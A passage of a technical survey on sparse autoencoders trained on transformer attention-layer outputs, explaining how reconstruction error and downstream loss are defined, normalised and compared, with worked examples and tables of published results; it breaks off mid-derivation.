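# Reconstruction error and downstream loss in sparse dictionaries trained on attention-layer outputs

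## Attention head outputs and the dictionaries trained on them

Attention heads in transformer language models move information from one part of a text to another. Each attention layer has several heads, which jointly produce a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every word. Nobody can interpret this vector by looking at it. A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions, a few of which combine to approximate the vector. If people can recognise what each direction stands for, they can read the vector as a short list of meanings.

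The dictionary's approximation is never exact, and researchers measure its quality in two ways. Reconstruction error is the distance between the approximation and the original vector. Downstream loss is how much worse the model's predictions get when the approximation replaces the original. The two measures often rise and fall together, but a dictionary can do well on one and badly on the other.

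Researchers want such a dictionary because heads make poor units of explanation. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimate that about 90% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers use as a test bed, do at least two different jobs. They based the estimate on their own dictionaries, but they also checked one head without using the dictionaries. Removing that head did more damage than removing any other head in its layer, both on a digit-copying task and on an unrelated URL-completion task.

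### From the residual stream to the attention output

A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this stream as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as an embedding of the token, and every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 dimensions and passes through 12 attention layers with 12 heads each. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) sit between the attention layers and work on one token position at a time, so only the attention layers move information between positions.

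Take one attention layer, and let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$ (after a rescaling step that does not matter here). Each head $h$ has three matrices of its own, which turn $x_j$ into a query, a key and a value:

$$q^h_j = W^h_Q x_j, \qquad k^h_j = W^h_K x_j, \qquad v^h_j = W^h_V x_j.$$

These vectors are short, with $d_{\text{head}} = 64$ entries in GPT-2 Small. To work out the head's output at position $i$, the layer compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position up to and including $i$, and turns the resulting scores into attention weights:

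$$A^h_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q^h_i \cdot k^h_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The head's output is the average of the value vectors under these weights:

$$z^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, v^h_j.$$

An induction head, a simple case, continues sequences that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose "blackboard" appears early on, split into the tokens "black" and "board", and the current token is a second "black". The head puts most of its attention weight on the earlier "board", so its output is close to the value vector at that position.

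The layer now joins the outputs of all $H$ heads end to end into one vector, the concatenated head outputs $z = [z^1, \dots, z^H]$ (the position index can go from here on). In GPT-2 Small that gives $12 \times 64 = 768$ entries, as many as the residual stream has. A last matrix, the output projection $W_O$, maps $z$ to the attention output $o$, which the layer adds to the stream. Elhage and colleagues cut $W_O$ into one block of columns per head, which shows that the joining is only a matter of bookkeeping:

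$$o = W_O z = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W^h_O z^h.$$

Each head contributes its own term, and the terms simply add. It follows that an error in one head's part of $z$ can enter the residual stream only through that head's block, and that errors in two heads' parts can add up or cancel once they get there. The step from $z$ to $o$ is linear, whatever happens in the softmax before it. (Some architectures add a complication. In Google's Gemma 2 models, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues show in *Gemma Scope* (2024), the attention block ends with a normalisation step after $W_O$, so the path from $z$ to the stream is not quite linear there.)

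Papers use similar names for dictionaries trained on different activations. Kissane and colleagues call their dictionaries "Attention Output SAEs", although they train them on $z$, before the output projection. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, use nearly the same label for dictionaries trained on $o$. Here "attention output" always means $o$.

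### The sparse autoencoder

Most dictionaries for attention layers are sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE has two parts: an encoder, which looks at a vector and decides how much of each direction to use, and a decoder, which adds the directions up. Applied to $z$, it gives the decomposition

$$z = \hat z + \varepsilon(z), \qquad \hat z = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(z)\, d_i + b.$$

Here $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are the dictionary's directions, also called features, each of length one. The coefficients $f_i(z)$ are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero on any given token. The bias $b$ is a fixed vector that the decoder adds every time. Whatever the sum fails to capture is the error vector $\varepsilon(z)$. This form comes from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, who used it on the MLP of a one-layer model. In their version the encoder is a single linear map followed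 by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero:

$$f_i(z) = \operatorname{ReLU}(w_i \cdot z + c_i).$$

The dictionary has many more directions than $z$ has dimensions. For most layers of GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues used $m = 24{,}576$ directions, or 32 per dimension. One feature they studied closely, in a smaller two-layer model, is active when "board" is likely to come next because it followed the current word earlier in the text. Representing this pattern may well take a separate feature for each of many words, which is one argument for large dictionaries.

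With so many directions available, exact reconstruction would be easy and would tell nobody anything, so everything depends on forcing the encoder to use few of them. There are several ways to do this. The original one adds a penalty on the sum of the coefficients (their L1 norm) to the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|z - \hat z\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(z).$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a larger error. The directions must have length one because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

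The penalty is meant to set small coefficients to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that remain. Suppose the correct coefficient for a single direction is $a$. Training looks for the $f$ that minimises $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is $f = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a coefficient that should be 2 comes out as 1.75, and any coefficient below 0.25 becomes zero. The reconstruction therefore falls short even along the directions that the dictionary has found.

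Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this shrinkage with the TopK rule. The encoder computes all the coefficients, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The training loss then needs no sparsity penalty, so they use the squared error plus a small auxiliary term to revive dead features, which have stopped activating. TopK also fixes L0, the average number of active features per token, at $k$ in advance. With the L1 penalty, one has to try values of $\lambda$ until L0 reaches the desired value, which makes it harder to compare two dictionaries at equal sparsity.

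The drawback of TopK is that it uses $k$ features for every token, however much information there is to represent. Lieberum and colleagues use a third rule, JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold, keeps coefficients above it unchanged and sets those below it to zero. Their training loss directly penalises the number of active features, so the count can vary from token to token. In work on attention layers, Kissane and colleagues use L1 for their GPT-2 Small dictionaries, Wang and colleagues use TopK, and Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU. In every case, the training loss measures reconstruction error by squared distance.

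### Why one dictionary serves all the heads of a layer

For a layer with twelve heads, Kissane and colleagues trained one dictionary on the whole of $z$ instead of twelve small ones, because a feature may be spread across heads. According to the attention superposition hypothesis, several heads can each contribute part of a unit of behaviour while also taking part in other units. If two heads each write half of a feature, a dictionary trained on either head alone can capture only that half. A dictionary trained on the concatenated vector can represent the whole feature as one direction with nonzero entries in both heads' coordinates.

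The second choice was to train on $z$ rather than $W_O z$. Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features in both, since one is a linear function of the other. They preferred $z$ because each direction $d_i$ then splits into slices, one per head, whose lengths roughly indicate which heads write the feature. In $W_O z$, the heads' contributions are already summed. However, even if the features are the same, the reconstruction errors may differ, because $W_O$ stretches some directions of $z$ and shrinks others.

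Gemma Scope also uses a joint dictionary on the concatenated heads. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) instead defines features on the output of one head at a time. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), which studies an image-and-text model, gives each head a separate encoder to prevent what it calls "cross-head entanglement", but uses a single decoder to predict the attention output from all the heads' features. The concern about entanglement is reasonable, because a joint encoder can respond to any pattern across heads, including one that arises only because two heads happen to be active on the same texts. A direction that spans two heads is therefore not proof that the heads work together.

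Joint training has another consequence, which follows from the arithmetic. The squared error on $z$ is the sum of the squared errors on the heads' slices,

$$\|\varepsilon\|_2^2 = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \|\varepsilon^h\|_2^2,$$

so a head whose outputs are large and varied can dominate the sum, and a quiet head can go almost unreconstructed without much effect on the total. Whether the quiet head matters to the model is a separate question, and nothing in the training loss bears on it.

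### Splicing, and what squared error leaves out

Measuring how reconstruction error affects the model requires splicing the SAE's reconstruction into the forward pass. The model runs as usual up to the chosen layer and computes $z$ at every position. The SAE encodes and decodes each $z$, and the reconstruction $\hat z$ replaces it. The layer then applies $W_O$ to $\hat z$ and adds the result to the residual stream, and the remaining layers run with their weights unchanged. This replacement removes the error term $\varepsilon$, so any change in the model's predictions results from its removal. When Kissane and colleagues want to delete single features without disturbing anything else, they keep the error term and splice in $\hat z + \varepsilon$, which equals $z$ before any feature is deleted.

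The usual measure of the predictions is cross-entropy loss. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large sample of text and measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. GPT-2 Small has a loss of 3.139 nats on the web text used in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). That loss corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 4% for the right token. If splicing raises the loss by 0.1 nats, that probability falls by roughly a tenth.

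Raw squared errors and raw loss increases are hard to interpret on their own, so papers usually divide the squared error by the variance of the activations, and the loss increase by the increase from removing the activation entirely. The normalized error still measures a distance inside one layer, while the normalized loss increase measures an effect on the output of the whole model.

Reconstruction error and downstream loss could diverge. If $W_O$ maps some direction of $z$ to almost nothing, an error along it counts in full during training but barely changes the predictions. Conversely, a small error may fall on a direction to which later layers are very sensitive. Wang and colleagues measured how unevenly directions matter in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B by keeping only those along which the attention output varies most (the ones with the largest singular values). They needed 39.1%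 of the dimensions to recover over 99% of the loss increase caused by zeroing the attention output, compared with 95.3% for MLP outputs. This does not show that the two measures conflict, because the dispensable directions also had the least variance, so a dictionary could reduce squared error only slightly by reconstructing them.

Gao and colleagues provide better evidence of a conflict. They compared dictionaries with 128 active features per token, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. At the same squared error, TopK dictionaries damaged the model's predictions less than dictionaries with other activation functions. So squared error and sparsity do not fully determine downstream loss, at least in the residual stream.

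Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries without using the features' effects on the model's output, and saw this as an advantage because those effects could then serve as an independent check on the features. Braun and colleagues see it as a defect. They argue that SAEs "focus on the wrong goal" because a feature's contribution to squared error may have little to do with its importance for the model's behaviour, so a dictionary of limited size can waste room on features that the model barely uses. Both groups assume that a feature's contribution to squared error can differ from its importance to the model. For attention layers, the question is how much the two differ, and which properties of the heads, the output projection and the training determine the difference.

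## How reconstruction error and downstream loss are measured

Both measurements need text that the dictionary was not trained on. One run of the unmodified model over this text gives the activations $z$, their reconstructions $\hat z$ and the clean loss. A second run, with $\hat z$ spliced in place of $z$, gives the spliced loss. Papers then divide by different quantities and average over different tokens, so the same dictionary could have a reported error of 5% in one paper and 20% in another.

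### Squared error and its normalised forms

Mean squared error (MSE) is closest to what training minimises:

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\|z - \hat z\|_2^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all tokens in the sample. Some implementations also divide by the number of dimensions, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, do in their training loss. For GPT-2 Small, that step alone makes the figure 768 times smaller.

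MSE also depends on how large the activations are. Bussmann and Leask trained dictionaries on the residual streams of two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. One of their GPT-2 dictionaries has an MSE of 1.210 and one of their Pythia dictionaries has an MSE of 0.030, yet the two preserve their models' predictions about equally well. Raw MSE is therefore useful only for comparing dictionaries trained on the same activations.

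Dividing by the size of the activations removes this dependence, but there are two ways to define that size. One is the variance around the mean activation $\bar z$, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The other is the mean squared length, without centring:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|z - \hat z\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|z - \bar z\|_2^2}, \qquad \text{uncentred error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|z - \hat z\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_2^2}.$$

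An FVU of 1 is what one gets by answering every token with $\bar z$, and an uncentred error of 1 is what one gets by answering with the zero vector. The denominators differ by the squared length of the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|z - \bar z\|_2^2 + \|\bar z\|_2^2.$$

Suppose $\|\bar z\|_2^2$ is three times the variance. A dictionary with an FVU of 0.20 then has an uncentred error of 0.05. A constant output of $\bar z$, which contains no information about the text, has an uncentred error of only 0.25. A dictionary can therefore lower its uncentred error by reproducing a constant, which its bias $b$ can supply with no features active.

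*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) uses a third variant, which divides the length of the error by the length of the activation for each token, without subtracting the mean activation, and then averages the ratios. The lengths are not squared, so the reported figure of 0.342 for one ordinary dictionary corresponds to roughly 12% of the squared length. Averaging the ratios also gives short and long activations equal weight, whereas long activations dominate the sums in the two formulas above.

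Reconstruction error, however it is normalised, does not show how much the error affects the model's predictions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, compared several kinds of dictionary on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. At 6,144 features, the normalised error was 0.064 for a ReLU dictionary and 0.061 for a BatchTopK dictionary, a relative of TopK that fixes the number of active features per batch of tokens. Despite these similar errors, splicing in the ReLU dictionary shifted the model's cross-entropy by 4.66 nats, compared with 1.74 for the BatchTopK dictionary.

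FVU is also unreliable for comparing different parts of a model. Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries on the residual stream, the MLPs and the attention layers had roughly comparable FVU, but the loss increase was consistently higher for the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because each attention or MLP layer contributes only a small fraction of the stream. For example, if an attention output has 5% of the stream's variance, an FVU of 0.30 on that output leaves an error equal to 1.5% of the stream's variance, compared with 30% for the same FVU on the stream itself.

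### Cosine similarity and shrinkage

Cosine similarity compares only directions:

$$\cos(z, \hat z) = \frac{z \cdot \hat z}{\|z\|_2\,\|\hat z\|_2},$$

again averaged over tokens. It is 1 when the reconstruction points exactly the right way, whatever its length. High values can sound better than they are. Even if someone rescaled each reconstruction to its best possible length, the remaining squared error would be $1 - \cos^2$ of the squared length of $z$, so a cosine similarity of 0.9 implies an uncentred error of at least 19% on that token. A large mean also pushes the cosine up, for the same reason that it pushes the uncentred error down.

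Because cosine similarity ignores length, it misses the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage separately, with the relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$. It is the number by which one should divide all the reconstructions to make the squared error as small as possible, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat z\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat z \cdot z]}.$$

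A value of $\gamma$ below 1 indicates shrinkage. For example, a dictionary with a single feature and a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ outputs 1/2 when the correct output is 1. The cosine similarity is 1, but $\gamma$ is 1/2 and the squared error is a quarter of the target's squared length.

A good $\gamma$ is little evidence by itself that a dictionary reconstructs well. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares domain-specific dictionaries with those of Gemma Scope. Both groups have a $\gamma$ close to 1, but the domain-specific dictionaries explain about 15 to 20% more variance, and their reconstructions have higher cosine similarity and preserve more of the model's loss.

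### Loss increase and loss recovered

Write $\text{CE}_{\text{clean}}$, $\text{CE}_{\text{splice}}$ and $\text{CE}_{\text{abl}}$ for the cross-entropy of the unmodified model, of the model with the reconstruction spliced in, and of the model with the activation ablated. The two standard measures are

$$\text{loss increase} = \text{CE}_{\text{splice}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{splice}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{abl}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

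The loss increase is the rise in the model's loss, in nats, when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the layer's output. Lieberum and colleagues use it as their primary measure, with FVU as a secondary one. It is hard to interpret without knowing how much the loss rises when the layer is removed altogether. If removing an attention layer raises the loss by 0.03 nats, a dictionary that raises it by 0.02 has preserved little of what the layer does. Loss recovered includes this comparison, but the result then depends on the ablation as much as on the dictionary.

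For example, a model might have a clean loss of 3.00 nats. If setting the head outputs of one attention layer to zero raises the loss to 3.10, and splicing in a dictionary's reconstruction raises it to 3.02, the dictionary adds 0.02 nats and recovers 80% of the increase caused by zero ablation. If replacing the head outputs with their mean raises the loss only to 3.05, the same dictionary recovers 60% of that increase. In the same model's residual stream, zero ablation might raise the loss to 11.00. A dictionary trained there that adds 0.20 nats, for a spliced loss of 3.20, would recover 97.5%.

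| Site and baseline | Ablated loss | Spliced loss | Loss increase | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer, zero ablation | 3.10 | 3.02 | 0.02 | 80% |
| Attention layer, mean ablation | 3.05 | 3.02 | 0.02 | 60% |
| Residual stream, zero ablation | 11.00 | 3.20 | 0.20 | 97.5% |

The residual-stream dictionary has by far the best percentage, but it raises the loss about ten times as much as the attention dictionary does. The attention dictionary lowers the geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the right token by about 2%, and the residual-stream dictionary lowers it by about 18%.

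The losses that Mendoza-Smith reports show the same thing in a real model. Zeroing the residual stream of Qwen2.5-3B after layer 24 raises the loss from 2.29 to 23.30 nats. His standard dictionary recovers 93.6% of that 21-nat gap, but the remaining 6.4% is about 1.3 nats, enough to cut the probability of the right token to roughly a quarter of its original value. At layer 12, where his dictionary recovers 98.3%, the loss is still about 0.23 nats higher than the original model's.

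### The choice of ablation baseline

Kissane and colleagues discuss these problems in Appendix C of their paper. They report loss recovered relative to zero ablation, a baseline they say they chose for consistency with Bricken and colleagues. They concede that zero ablation may be too harsh, and that mean ablation or resample ablation (replacing the activation with one from another piece of text) may be more principled. They also warn that percentages are hard to compare between sites, because a residual-stream dictionary should have a much higher percentage than an attention dictionary even if it damages the predictions more. They therefore recommend also recording the raw cross-entropy with and without the dictionary.

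The argument against zero ablation is that later layers have adapted to an input with a certain average, which zeros remove. This can make the model's predictions worse than uniform guessing. A model that assigned equal probability to each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen2.5's vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.9 nats, half the zero-ablated loss of 23.30 above. So part of the gap between the clean and zero-ablated losses does not come from losing information about the text.

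A dictionary can close that part of the gap without using any features. In the worked example, a dictionary whose bias equals $\bar z$ and whose features never activate would perform mean ablation. Its loss would be 3.05, a recovery of 50% relative to zero ablation, so a constant vector could achieve 50 of the 80 percentage points that the real dictionary recovers.

Mean ablation also uses the same baseline as FVU, because a constant output of $\bar z$ has an FVU of 1 and recovers 0% relative to mean ablation. Zero ablation corresponds to the uncentred error in the same way, with the zero vector as the constant output. A paper that reports FVU alongside recovery relative to zero ablation therefore uses a different baseline for each. In GPT-2, the effect of zero ablation also depends on where it is applied, because the attention layer's output projection adds a fixed bias vector that remains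 when $z$ is zeroed but disappears when the attention output $o$ is zeroed.

One can convert between the baselines if one knows how much damage each ablation does:

$$1 - R_{\text{mean}} = (1 - R_{\text{zero}}) \times \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{mean}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $R$ stands for loss recovered. Bussmann and Leask publish both percentages for ten dictionaries, all on the residual stream. Five of them are enough to show the pattern:

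| Model and layer | Features | L0 | MSE | Recovered (zero ablation) | Recovered (mean ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.631 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.144 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 3 | 8,192 | 51.0 | 0.030 | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 3 | 16,384 | 43.2 | 0.024 | 98.3% | 97.9% |

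Mean ablation gives the lower figure in every case. By the conversion formula, zero ablation raises the loss about 1.4 to 1.5 times as much as mean ablation in the GPT-2 layer, and about 1.2 times as much in the Pythia layer. Dictionaries within a layer rank the same under both baselines, because each dictionary's loss increase is the only part of the formula that varies between them. The baseline becomes a problem when the dictionaries being compared come from different layers or models.

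The differences in the table are small because these dictionaries recover almost all of the loss. A dictionary that recovers 80% relative to zero ablation would drop to about 71% at the GPT-2 ratio. An attention layer has its own ratio, which has to be measured.

### Percentages outside the usual range

Loss recovered is negative when the model predicts worse with the reconstruction than with zeros. Mendoza-Smith found this in the last layer of Pythia-70M, where even his standard dictionary recovered −55%. Another dictionary, whose directions each use only seven of the 512 coordinates, recovered −35%. Its error was about 37% as long as the activation, compared with 100% for the zero vector. In layer 1, a dictionary with the same restriction had a larger error, 57%, but recovered 74%.

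Loss recovered can also exceed 100%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw this with dictionaries trained on the concatenated head outputs of layer 27 in Gemma-7B, where they found that mean ablation lowered the loss. They link this to their text, which differed from Gemma's training data. If a layer hurts predictions on the evaluation text, a dictionary that reconstructs its output imperfectly can lower the loss.

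If mean ablation lowers the loss at a site, recovery relative to mean ablation is meaningless there because the denominator is negative. For example, if mean ablation lowers the loss by 0.01 and a dictionary raises it by 0.02, the formula gives 300%. This is more likely with attention layers than with the residual stream, since removing a single attention layer often changes the loss very little.

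*ScopeSAE* (2026) presents a negative loss increase as an achievement of its method. It attributes the improvement to the dictionary discarding a part of the activation that is almost perpendicular to the gradient of the prediction. This property may be useful. But if the dictionary is meant to explain the original model, a reconstruction that makes the model better has still changed what the model does, and measuring the loss increase counts that change in the dictionary's favour.

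### KL divergence between original and spliced predictions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the spliced model with the original model instead of with the text. Let $p$ be the original model's probabilities for the next token at some position, and $\hat p$ the probabilities after splicing. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \hat p) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{\hat p(v)},$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary, and the reported figure is the average over positions. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. At a single position it equals the loss increase that one would expect if the next token were a random draw from $p$, the original model's own prediction. Real text does not follow $p$ exactly, and that is why the measured loss increase can be negative.

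Improvements at some tokens can also cancel harm at others when the loss increase is averaged. Suppose the model has only two tokens to choose from and gives each a probability of 0.5. At one position, splicing raises the probability of the right token to 0.8. At another, splicing lowers it to 0.3125. The loss falls by 0.47 nats at the first position and rises by 0.47 at the second, so the average loss increase is zero, even though the average KL divergence is about 0.15 nats.

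KL divergence does not measure whether a change helped or hurt. Like the loss increase, it is an absolute quantity, so judging its size requires comparing it with the divergence that ablation causes.

Neither the KL divergence nor the loss increase shows whether the model reaches its predictions in the same way as before. Braun and colleagues compared dictionaries with similar loss increases by measuring the squared error in the activations of later layers. At layer 6, a dictionary trained to reconstruct the activation increased the loss by 0.144 nats. One trained only to preserve the final predictions increased it by 0.145 nats but caused much larger errors in the later layers. Training a dictionary to match the later activations as well reduced these errors to about the first dictionary's level.

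### Evaluation details that change the figures

Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained their dictionaries on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and tested them on held-out pages and on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103. For a JumpReLU dictionary with 3,072 features, the normalised error was only slightly higher on WikiText-103 than on the held-out pages (0.058 against 0.051), but the shift in cross-entropy was more than five times as large (3.27 nats against 0.59).

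The size of the sample matters most when the effects are small. Suppose splicing typically moves the loss on a single token by 0.5 nats in one direction or the other. With 5,000 tokens, the standard error of the average is about 0.007 nats, a third of the 0.02 in the worked example. Where mean ablation costs 0.05, that alone is an uncertainty of 14 percentage points in the loss recovered. Mendoza-Smith measures reconstruction error on 5,000 tokens but uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens for the loss, and leaves out the padding that fills up short texts. With 128,000 tokens, the standard error in the example falls to about 0.0014 nats. (Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.)

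Kissane and colleagues trained all their dictionaries with a context length of 128 tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 128 for a one-layer model, 1,024 for Gemma-7B and 2,048 for Pythia-2.8B. Context length matters more for attention than for other parts of a model, because an attention layer can only move information that is within the context. An induction head, for example, can find many more earlier repetitions in 2,048 tokens than in 128. Longer texts can therefore make the increase in loss from ablating the layer larger, and they also produce activations that the dictionary would rarely receive from short texts. Since both the numerator and the denominator of the loss recovered can change, one cannot predict whether the percentage will rise or fall.

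At the first position, a head can attend only to that position, so its attention weight is 1 and its output is the value vector there. If every text starts with the same special marker, $z$ at that position is the same vector in every text, and a dictionary can memorise it. In the residual stream of many transformers, including GPT-2, the vector at the first position is far longer than the others. If it is 30 times as long as each of the others, then in a 128-token text it contributes 900 units of squared length, while the other 127 positions contribute 127 in total. A dictionary that reconstructed the first vector perfectly and returned zeros everywhere else would have an uncentred error of only 12%.

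Splicing at the first position also affects the rest of the text, because every later token can attend to that position in every later layer. An evaluator can exclude the position from the averages, leave its original activation in place, or do both, and these choices give different results for the same dictionary.

Kissane and colleagues evaluate each GPT-2 layer separately, so every dictionary receives activations from an otherwise intact model. Replacing the attention outputs of all twelve layers with their reconstructions at once is a harder test. The first reconstruction alters the residual stream, so the second layer computes its attention weights and values from the altered stream, and its dictionary has to encode activations unlike those it saw in training. If each layer's reconstruction raises the loss by 0.02 nats alone, the joint increase need not be 0.24 nats, because errors can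 compound or partly cancel. The ablated loss used as a baseline must also come from ablating the same twelve layers together. Reconstruction error becomes ambiguous in the later layers, because $\hat z$ can be compared either with the altered $z$ that the dictionary received or with the $z$ of the unmodified model. Only the second comparison includes the error carried over from earlier layers.

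## What published attention-output dictionaries score

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues scored one dictionary for each of GPT-2 Small's twelve attention layers. Each dictionary reconstructs $z$, and the loss recovered is relative to zero ablation. The last row shows the share of features that the researchers could interpret in a random sample of 30 per layer. At this sample size, the 60% for layer 8 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

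| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3 | 20 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 8 |
| Loss recovered | 99% | 78% | 90% | 84% | 88% | 85% | 82% | 83% | 76% | 83% | 85% | 89% |
| Interpretable | 97% | 87% | 97% | 77% | 97% | 80% | 77% | 70% | 60% | 77% | 80% | 63% |

A dictionary for the second layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer research model, recovers 87% of the downstream loss with 12 active features per token. The same researchers' dictionary for layer 6 of Gemma-2B, a larger model from Google, recovers only 75% with 90 active features per token.

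At layer 0, three features per token recover 99% of the loss, whereas 20 features recover only 76% at layer 8. More features usually help within a layer, but across these twelve layers the loss recovered falls as L0 rises (the correlation is −0.85, or −0.67 without layer 0). This is probably because some layers' outputs are more complex. With an L1 penalty, training determines L0, so a complex layer can end up with both more active features and a worse score. Layer 0 receives only token and position embeddings, which may make its output easy to describe. But depth can't fully explain the pattern, because layer 1 recovers just 78% with 20 features.

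The table does not include reconstruction errors or raw losses. Without the errors, one cannot tell whether the layer 8 dictionary reconstructs $z$ badly or reconstructs most of it well but misses something that matters for the loss. The missing 24% could be 0.01 nats or 0.1 nats, depending on the raw losses.

### Raw losses for Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the raw losses for dictionaries trained on $z$ in four layers of Gemma-7B and five layers of Pythia-2.8B. They compared standard SAEs, which use a ReLU and an L1 penalty, with their Gated SAEs. A Gated SAE selects the active features in one step and computes their strengths in another, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first step. The standard dictionaries below have 196,608 features and the Gated ones have 131,072, because a Gated SAE takes more compute to train per feature.

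The table shows some of their results, with the increases computed by subtracting the clean loss. As before, a $\gamma$ below 1 indicates shrinkage.

| Model and layer | Increase from zero ablation | Method | L0 | $\gamma$ | Loss increase | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, 6 | 0.1869 | Standard | 15.4 | 0.720 | 0.0563 | 69.9% |
| Gemma-7B, 6 | 0.1869 | Standard | 54.6 | 0.846 | 0.0272 | 85.4% |
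| Gemma-7B, 6 | 0.1869 | Gated | 16.4 | 1.014 | 0.0270 | 85.5% |
| Gemma-7B, 13 | 0.0140 | Standard | 22.6 | 0.721 | 0.0055 | 60.8% |
| Gemma-7B, 13 | 0.0140 | Gated | 13.2 | 1.000 | 0.0033 | 76.6% |
| Gemma-7B, 13 | 0.0140 | Gated | 28.1 | 0.992 | 0.0051 | 63.8% |
| Gemma-7B, 20 | 0.0300 | Standard | 18.7 | 0.759 | 0.0065 | 78.4% |
| Gemma-7B, 20 | 0.0300 | Gated | 18.7 | 1.016 | 0.0040 | 86.6% |
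| Gemma-7B, 27 | 0.5393 | Standard | 0.0 | 1.009 | −0.1135 | 121.0% |
| Gemma-7B, 27 | 0.5393 | Standard | 9.7 | 0.829 | −0.1455 | 127.0% |
| Gemma-7B, 27 | 0.5393 | Gated | 6.6 | 1.008 | −0.0020 | 100.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B, 12 | 0.0432 | Standard | 16.1 | 0.780 | 0.0208 | 51.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B, 20 | 0.0571 | Standard | 18.3 | 0.870 | 0.0071 | 87.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B, 28 | 0.0062 | Standard | 20.6 | 0.771 | 0.0027 | 57.2% |

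At layer 6 of Gemma-7B, a Gated dictionary with 16 active features raises the loss as little as a standard one with 55. At layer 20, where both kinds have an L0 of 18.7, the Gated dictionary raises the loss by about 40% less. At layer 13, the Gated dictionary with 28 active features raises the loss more than the one with 13. The difference is only 0.0018 nats, but it equals 13 percentage points of loss recovered because zeroing this layer raises the loss by only 0.0140 nats. Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute irregularities of this kind to difficulties in training.

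Loss increase and loss recovered can rank dictionaries from different layers in opposite orders, because zero ablation raises the loss much more in some layers than in others. Among the sparse standard dictionaries for layers 6, 13 and 20 of Gemma-7B, the one for layer 13 has the smallest loss increase but also the lowest loss recovered. In Pythia-2.8B, the dictionary for layer 28 increases the loss by less than half as many nats as the one for layer 20, but it recovers only 57% of the loss, compared with 87% for layer 20.

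The published results for these dictionaries do not include the squared error, but $\gamma$ puts a floor under it. Let $U$ be the uncentred error. By the definition of $\gamma$, the mean squared length of the reconstruction is $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\hat z \cdot z]$. Expanding the squared error then gives

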